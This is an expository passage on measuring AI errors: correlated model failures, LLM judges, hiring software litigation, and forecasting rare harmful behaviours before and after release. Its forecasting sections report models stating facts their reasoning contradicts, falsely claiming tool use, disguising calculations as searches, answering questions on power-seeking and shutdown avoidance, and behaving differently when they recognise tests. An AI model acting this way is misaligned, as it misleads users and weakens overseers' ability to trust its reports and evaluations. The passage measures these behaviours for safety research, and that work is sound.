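One copy alone was right 70.2% of the time. If the copies' errors were independent, a majority vote of nine would be right about 90% of the time. The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, with a margin of error of 5.2 points, so it may not have been worse than a single copy, but it showed no benefit from having ten. The error correlation between copies was 0.70, which by the effective-number formula makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. With 40 copies, the market was right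 69.6% of the time and the effective number was still below 1.5.

Begin and colleagues also ran four models from different companies separately, outside the market. The average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. For Llama, the correlation was higher inside the market (0.70) than outside it (0.59), perhaps because traders could see the current price before betting.

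Much of the correlation seems to come from preference training, in which a developer trains a model towards answers that raters prefer. The open model family Tulu 3 allows a direct test because its developer released versions from before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so its errors became rarer but the remaining ones were more likely to coincide.

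Telling the ten traders to adopt different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, was cheaper than buying a second model and lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. All these results come from two-answer questions about popular misconceptions, which Begin and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the correlations.

### Shared errors and human forecasts

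People who rely on models that share errors could start to make the same errors themselves. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise".

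That figure probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), which is the same for every forecaster. If two people who knew nothing about some coin tosses named random probabilities between 40% and 60%, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99, even though they shared no bias and neither influenced the other. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier research measured errors the same way. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

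To see whether the models had influenced people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts before the launch with those from early 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards the truth. After correcting for the move towards the truth, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points between its forecasts and theirs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them.

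The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also covered only the first few months after the launch, and Spiro used later models that nobody could have consulted at the time. So the result is weak evidence that models had no influence on the skilled forecasters on Metaculus, and less experienced users may rely on models more.

Spiro's last comparison suggests that the influence may run the other way, with models learning these biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's average errors on different subjects already correlated with the models' errors at 0.87, and the correlation disappeared afterwards. But the comparison covers only five subjects, too few to rule out chance.

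### Models that grade other models

When evaluators use one model to judge another, the judge may accept errors it would make itself. Suppose a judge has no answer key and marks an answer right if it matches its own. On a test of 100 questions, the judge answers 80 correctly. A weaker model gets 70 of those 80 right and none of the other 20. If the two models choose the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20, the judge gives the weaker model a score of 82 instead of 70.

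A stronger model correctly answers the 80 questions that the judge gets right and ten more, which the judge marks wrong. If the stronger model and the judge also give the same wrong answer to six of the remaining ten questions, the stronger model's score is 86. The real difference between the stronger and weaker models is 20 points, but the judge reports a difference of four.

Kim and colleagues found on the Helm data that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

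A panel of AI judges helps less than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In about half of those items, the judges reported a contradiction when the correct label was something else, a systematic error that more votes cannot remove.

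The ten judges that Hossain and colleagues studied were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges overall, but to only 2.9 on a set of comparisons about safety. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with commercial "decision models" and finds that the two tend to err on the same cases. The paper's possible explanations include shared training data and reading instructions too literally. Another is that the human raters disagreed with each other, in which case some of the supposed errors are disputes about the right label.

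In a safety evaluation, a minor harm that all the judges overlook will count as safe, and a developer may then release a model that repeats it to millions of users. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers. A sample that people have graded carefully would show how many errors the judge misses and how many it flags wrongly.

### How much agreement to expect

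Most of these studies compare models with a baseline in which errors are independent, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. The studies it affects include the paper by Kim and colleagues, which Nikhil Garg also co-wrote.

If two models each answer 75% of questions correctly, a baseline that uses only their accuracy predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of questions. But if half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model has an independent 50% chance on the hard half, they will both be right or both be wrong on 75% of questions. The extra 12.5 points come entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions, the same cause that Eckhardt and Lee proposed for programs that fail together.

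Jo and colleagues reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face data with a statistical method from psychological testing that estimates each question's difficulty. Under this method, the excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

The method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a low correlation does not prove that the models are independent. If all the models get a question wrong because they learned the same falsehood, the method treats it as a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them was little more than noise. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models, whose different answers showed that some questions were not hard for everyone.

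The same thing happened with 40 simple models of one type that predicted people's incomes. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. They cannot tell whether the Helm models really share errors or whether the same questions are just difficult for them.

For estimating harm, the cause of a shared error matters less than the fact that the models share it. If five banks' models all wrongly reject the same person, that person gets no loan from any of them, whatever the cause. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs that students had written separately also failed on the same inputs.

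The right remedy depends on why the models share errors. Buying from different suppliers should help if the cause is shared training data or architecture. It will not help if some applicants are hard for any model to assess, and those cases need better information or a human decision. A buyer cannot tell from the 60% agreement on Helm which remedy to choose.

### Training models to fail on different cases

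In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with only one set of training data can produce several models that rarely all fail on the same person. If each model has a 10% chance of being wrong about someone, five models trained on separate data would all be wrong in one case in 100,000, while five copies of one model would all be wrong in one case in ten.

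Retraining the same kind of model on the same data can help if the error came from chance events during training, such as the model's random starting values. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some training methods, the risk of a joint error falls exponentially with the number of runs. The method must be replicable, meaning that with the same random values it almost always produces the same model from different samples of data. Its errors depend mainly on the random values, so new values give another chance of getting a case right.

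Repeated training cannot supply information missing from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a rare group and the training data contain 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance that the data include nobody from the group, in which case every model may reject its members. Lowering that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data. Cohen and colleagues prove that in some cases, whatever the training method, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail.

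These theorems concern models that sort cases into two classes and do not directly cover language models. Their measure is also the right one only when one correct decision is enough, as for an applicant who needs a single loan. If one wrong approval causes the harm, as when a fraudster applies to five banks, using separate models can make that harm more likely. If each bank's model independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving the fraudster, there is a 41% chance that at least one bank does so, compared with 10% if all five use the same model.

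### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California concerns Workday, which supplies screening software to many employers. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. One feature compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low".

Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. Four other people over 40 each report submitting hundreds of applications, nearly all unsuccessful, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). They allege that Workday's AI discriminates by age, and Mobley also alleges discrimination by race and disability.

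No court has found that the software discriminates. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin preliminarily allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. At that stage, the plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations that a common policy had affected them all. Lin accepted that using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants was such a policy, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight.

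The 2026 rulings mostly settle which claims can continue. In March, Lin held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, but dismissed some of the other claims and let the plaintiffs revise them, HR Dive reports. In June, Lin let claims under California law and federal disability law go ahead, according to MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026). In July, Lin refused to allow an immediate appeal of the age ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

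More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to reject proposed nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Part of the dispute is whether the applicants faced one tool or many. Workday argues that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data. It adds that each employer decides whether to switch the features on, and that recruiters make the final decisions. It also says there is no evidence that the features ever scored most of the people who joined the case.

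The public record contains no estimate of how often Workday's software wrongly ranks older applicants low. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include ages. The company has tested the software for bias, but a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the test data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*.

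Workday's most direct argument about cause is that the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. One would expect that if the features made no difference. But most applications fail anyway, and people who join a lawsuit about rejections have probably had many. A better test would compare how often similar applicants of different ages get interviews at employers with and without the features.

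## Forecasts of error rates checked against real use

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they know how often it will fail in use. Pre-release tests rarely contain more than a million prompts, but a popular model may answer billions. If a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the error rate, and that limit is often too high to show whether the model is safe enough to release.

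AI companies have published two ways to estimate how often a model will fail in use. One is to measure how close the model came to failing on each test prompt and extrapolate from the prompts where it came closest. The other is to replay past users' conversations with the new model and count its failures. OpenAI has checked forecasts from replayed conversations against its models' later behavior in use. Researchers have checked extrapolation only against larger tests.

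### How close each query comes to a failure

Jones, Tong and colleagues, working mostly at Anthropic, developed the extrapolation method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). The method relies on each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a given behaviour on one try. A single answer shows only whether the behaviour happened that time, but two queries that the model refused might have very different probabilities of getting a harmful answer on the next try, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion.

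For n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the paper defines three measures:

- Worst-query risk is the highest of the n probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once if the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

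Aggregate risk is the repetition formula with a different probability for each query. Despite the name, it does not measure aggregate harm, because it leaves out how many times the behaviour occurs and how much damage it does.

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ widely. Suppose one query in a set of 10,000 has a 50% probability and the rest have none. Both risks are then 50%, and a developer who finds the query can block it. If all 10,000 queries have a probability of 0.01%, worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but aggregate risk is 63% and blocking any single query would barely reduce it.

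### Extending the line to rarer queries

A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough idea of the error probability that only one query in 1,000 exceeds. The developer wants to know the level that only one in 100,000 exceeds, and the test probably contains no query above that level.

Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S be the share of queries that score above ψ. In a test of m queries, S is about i/m at the i-th highest score. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

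ln S = aψ + b.

To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting this score back into a probability gives p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, ln S falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue informally that language models should follow this pattern, but they do not prove it, so the method depends on whether real scores follow the line.

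The line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose that one test query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third, to 2.67 (a probability of 0.2%), for one query in 10,000, and then to 1.78 (1.7%) for one in 100,000. The method uses the more complicated score because a straight line through the logarithms of the probabilities themselves would reach 100% at one query in 100,000 and then rise above it, which is impossible.

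### How well extrapolation worked

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

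Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so this calculation needs no repeated sampling, but it misses every other way of giving the same information.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumes all the scores follow a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer who relies on them can end up releasing an unsafe model.

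The average error was about 50-fold, compared with about 250-fold for the simpler method. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average gap between forecast and outcome was under two percentage points. Larger tests reduced the average error, from about 100-fold with 100 queries to about 20-fold with 1,000.

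Extrapolation had a bigger advantage on behaviour frequency. Its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, compared with 2,000 to 11,000 for the simpler method. A modest error in estimating the highest scores leads to a huge error in estimating how rare such scores are. For aggregate risk, with 1,000 test queries, the average error was about 20-fold for extrapolation and 300-fold for the simpler method.

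In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. In some cases, no test query had a probability above 50% of producing this information, but a query in the larger set did. The forecast was above 50% in three quarters of these cases.

In another experiment, with no attacker, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different sets of instructions for ordinary jobs. Extrapolation was wrong by 5 percentage points on average, and the simpler method by 12. Extrapolation's advantage was smaller when no instructions in the test had pushed the model above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The errors were then 14 and 18 points.

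These results are for models from 2024, and the larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation. The queries in each test also came from the same generator as those in the larger set, whereas real users and attackers change what they ask.

### Where the line fails

In the most direct follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share. They selected prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast fell furthest short, the true figure was between 5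 and 246 times the forecast. This ratio showed no clear trend as models grew larger.

This was a hard test, because each forecast used only 44 prompts and the comparison picked the size at which each model did worst. An offensive first word is also a crude measure of harm. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts and five scores, the forecasts were too high on average for four of them. Whether forecasts are too high or too low seems to depend on what the developer measures.

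Forecasts can underestimate error rates when a kind of input is too rare to appear in the test. In one experiment, a model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are attacks that an algorithm has optimised against that model. A set of 891 prompts usually contains at least one of these attacks, but a test of 44 usually contains none, so the forecast line describes only the milder prompts. Drawing the line differently cannot fix this, because the milder prompts may carry no information about the attacks.

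Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until its risks follow the line. For a very small model, a small amount of this training cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts to roughly a third. Their first attempt on these prompts also improved the forecasts, but the trained models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force needs for the same accuracy. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then corrects for how much more likely each answer is from that version than from the original. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of these answers is 5,000 times as likely from it as from the original. Each harmful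 answer then counts as 1/5,000 of an occurrence, so the estimate for the original is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. A developer who took 500 samples from the original would probably see no harmful answers.

Angell and colleagues also found that testing only one answer per request can miss harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer also depended on how a request was worded. For one request to another small model, it was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

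Angell and colleagues used these estimates to forecast the worst case on unseen queries, and the forecast was close. But the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and random assignment probably put rewordings of the same request in both.

### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, which avoids extrapolation by using a large sample of what people really ask. The method cuts off past conversations after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about using a tool. The forecast rate for each kind is the share of replies that contain it.

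After the release, the same grader checks a sample of real conversations. Using the same grader makes the comparison fair, but it also lets a forecast match the outcome even if the grader misses many errors, as automatic graders often do with minor harms.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow the company to learn from their data. The sample excludes business accounts, coding agents, other companies' products built on the models, and conversations with attached files.

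OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
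|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| False claims about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

"Fabricated facts" are statements that a model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, the largest relative error for GPT-5.4.

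The forecast error for fabricated facts may matter more for aggregate harm. That forecast was too low by a factor of only 2.5, but it underestimated the rate by 195 cases per 100,000 replies, compared with 33 for calculator hacking. Over a billion replies, that would mean almost two million more fabrications than forecast.

To find the source of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using the same model. Neither the model nor the users' requests had changed, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the large forecast errors. Had it been perfect, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

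### Comparison with simpler forecasts

OpenAI already had a test set of adversarially chosen prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 cases across three releases. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13, and the adversarial test set did so in seven. Three of the test set's six misses were for extremist content, where it recorded no failures for any model and so could not show a change. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 and the test set in 16.

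An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall. Its success in forecasting false claims about tools and its failure in forecasting fabricated facts nearly cancelled each other out.

Deployment Simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. OpenAI emphasises the categories with large changes because they matter most to a decision about release. However, a developer does not know before release which categories these will be. For example, fabricated facts fell by half in the simulation but rose by a fifth in real use.

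The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published results compare the April forecasts with forecasts based on the old rates and on the adversarial test set, with some later corrections to those two alternatives. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either one. If they had no real advantage, results at least as good would occur 64% of the time against the old rates and 13% of the time against the adversarial test set. For the published results, the figures are 66% and 5%.

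### Whether models notice the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so forecasts should be based on tests that look like real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations. It seemed to recognise most of the traditional evaluations by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

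Models do not always look safer when they recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models on long agent tasks involving warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for raised or lowered its score substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

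### A check with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat, a public dataset, could take their place. They replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with five newer OpenAI models and compared the resulting error rates with those in real use. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11.

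Williams and colleagues compared the two sources directly on three models. Forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations. Forecasts from WildChat predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, against 50% by chance. That accuracy is useful to an auditor with no better data, but too low to settle a close comparison.

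The old conversations were least useful for forecasting agents' error rates. In six categories related to agents' work, such as false claims about tools or completed tasks, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this difference, since almost all the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rates.

### Behaviours rarer than one in 200,000

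OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. In a replay of 200,000 messages, a behaviour at that rate appears once on average, but a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages has an 82% chance of not appearing. If the rarer behaviour did appear once, its estimated rate would be one in 200,000, which is five times too high.

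At a hypothetical billion messages a day, the one-in-a-million behaviour would occur 1,000 times daily. The developer would have no usable measurement of it, because a replay of 200,000 messages without a single case would rule out only rates above about 15 in a million, or 15,000 cases a day. A thousand cases a day would matter if they were dangerous answers to medical questions, but hardly at all if they were clumsy sentences.

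Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour are harder to find because no grader checks for them. Williams and colleagues looked for them after GPT-5.4's release by auditing about 700,000 real conversations, and found none. They assumed the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour is almost certain to appear that often only if it occurs at least about 2.9 times in 100,000 replies. At a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur more than 28,000 times daily. The evidence that such audits work is one retrospective case, in which a replay would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

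The number of times a rare behaviour appears grows only in proportion to the sample size, so to see a one-in-a-million behaviour ten times, a developer would have to replay and grade about ten million messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the imbalance, much as Angell and colleagues do with unsafe versions of a model.

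In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare events in stages. They find the 10% of prompts that produce the longest answers, search among similar prompts for the 10% that produce still longer ones, and so on. After six stages, they reach answers so long that only one prompt in a million would produce them. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the resulting probabilities as rates in real use. Realistic examples of rare behaviour are also still difficult to find. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), no earlier training method for finding them beat a simple baseline.

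### What the forecasts leave out

Neither extrapolation nor replay measures how much harm each event does. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the probability of failure, the rate of events and their expected severity as separate things to assess. Replay gives only a rate, in which a fabricated film date and a fabricated drug dose count the same. The aggregate risk of Jones and colleagues is even less suited to estimating totals. It is above 99% when a behaviour is expected to occur five times, so it barely differs between five expected cases and 5,000.

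Neither method accounts for correlation between events, either. The formula for aggregate risk multiplies separate probabilities, which assumes that the answers are independent once the queries are fixed. A replayed rate of 35 in 100,000 is the same whether the cases are spread over a month or all occur on the day a tool breaks. OpenAI's data suggest that timing matters, because the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

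The way people use a model can also change after its release. Replay worked reasonably well between successive GPT-5 models, which people used in similar ways, but Williams and colleagues caution that this does not show it would work after a major change in what a model can do. A new feature could attract requests that no old conversation contains. Extrapolation is even more sensitive to such changes, because one new kind of query can determine the worst case. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical overall but have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

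Long agent tasks are the hardest to forecast. An agent may read files, call other programs and change a database, and a developer cannot safely let an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the agent's tools, using 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents. When the imitating model had access to the original files and past tool results, a model asked to pick out the real record was right only about half the time. The team checked the simulated rates against real use by replaying GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4, which is an easier test than forecasting a new model's behaviour.

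Replay also gives errors little chance to compound, because everything before the final reply comes from the old model and the new model never has to work with its own earlier mistakes. In early experiments with chat, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but it might for an agent that edits one document for hours.

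## Error counts from systems in public use

Once a system is in public use, researchers can count its errors instead of forecasting them. To estimate harm from that count, they also need the exposure (how much the system was used), a baseline (how often the same thing would happen without the system) and some evidence of what happened to the people affected. Of the five cases here, only the crash record of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has all three.

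| Case | Count | Exposure | Baseline | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews | Wrong answers to test questions | 4,326 searches in each of two tests | None | None |
| ChatGPT users in distress | Users who show signs of distress | Users active in a given week | None | None |
| Claude | Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or choices | 1.5 million conversations | None | A few users' own remarks |
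| ChatGPT's flattering update | None | About 500 million weekly users, for a few days | The previous version | No figures |
| Waymo | Crashes that injure someone | 271 million miles | Human drivers in the same areas | Injuries |

### Wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews

An AI Overview is a summary that Google's AI writes in response to a search. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure how often these summaries are wrong. Oumi used OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. According to the Times, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February.

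Oumi automated almost the whole process. A program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and converted it to text. GPT-5 then compared the overview with the known answer, and Oumi's own model checked whether the cited web pages supported each claim.

News outlets multiplied the error rate by Google's traffic. Search Engine Land, a trade site, started from more than five trillion searches a year and concluded that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. If every search showed an overview, a 9% error rate would mean 450 billion errors a year, or 51 million an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, estimates up to 225 billion a year. The same calculation gives that figure, or about 26 million an hour, if half of all searches show an overview.

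Oumi did not measure the share of searches with an overview or the error rate on ordinary searches, and the total depends heavily on both. The table shows the number of errors a year, in billions, for several possible values.

| Error rate per overview | Every search has an overview | Half do | One in five does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 450 | 225 | 90 |
| 3% | 150 | 75 | 30 |
| 1% | 50 | 25 | 10 |

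Even the lowest of these figures is more than a million errors an hour, so the claim that Google's overviews contain a very large number of errors is much more likely to be correct than any particular figure.

In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson disputes the error rate because Oumi used one AI to grade another, and because SimpleQA, in the spokesperson's view, is old, full of errors, and made up of questions unlike real searches.

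The first objection is fairly weak for the 91% figure, since comparing an answer with a known one is easy for a grading model. Oumi also had people check small samples of the grading. Oumi replies to the second objection that Google's models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA results when tested on Google's corrected version. But three points would be a third of a 9% error rate, so faulty test answers could account for a substantial part of it.

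The third objection is the most serious. OpenAI chose hard questions for SimpleQA, while many people use Google to find a shop's opening hours or a website they already know. The error rate on ordinary searches could be far lower than 9%, though it could be higher on some subjects. A larger test of the same kind would not settle this, because the doubt is about the choice of questions, and the random error is already less than one percentage point either way.

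Oumi also found that only 39% of the overviews in the second round were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. More than half of the correct ones included at least one claim that Oumi could not find in those pages. Unsupported claims became more common between the two rounds, even as accuracy improved. Such claims can still be true, and Oumi could not see exactly which text Google's model had received. But readers who check the cited pages will often be unable to confirm what an overview says.

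None of this shows whether the overviews leave people better or worse informed. Finding out would require giving the same questions to people using ordinary search results. Overviews that are wrong 9% of the time would be an improvement if those people ended up with a wrong answer 12% of the time, but would more than double the errors if the figure were 4%.

Oumi also did not observe any harm. A wrong overview can cause harm only if someone reads it, believes it and relies on it, and Google prints a warning about possible mistakes under each one, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The news reports combined two terms of the aggregate harm formula, an uncertain exposure and an error rate from unusual questions, but left out severity.

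### ChatGPT users who show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of serious mental distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the results into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
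|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and about three million, if they do not overlap at all.

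These are counts of people in difficulty, not of errors by ChatGPT. Someone who is already planning suicide may mention it to a chatbot, which might help them, make no difference or make things worse. The numbers in the first two rows would be large even if every answer were perfect, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are seriously ill. Emotional attachment is more closely tied to the product, but the figure does not show how many of these people would otherwise have had more human company.

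A baseline would help, such as the share of similar people who show the same signs in a week without using ChatGPT. That comparison could still be misleading, since people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. A fairer test would compare, over time, similar people who had been given different versions of the product.

Small errors in detection can also change the numbers greatly. Suppose one message in 10,000 truly shows signs of psychosis, and a detector catches all of these but also flags one in every 1,000 other messages. For every message it flagged correctly, it would flag about ten wrongly, so the measured rate would be about eleven times the true one. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and says it accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases. It also warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

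We also cannot tell from a weekly figure how many people are affected over a year. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people every week. Where the true number falls in this range affects both how severe the problem is and what kind of help would be useful.

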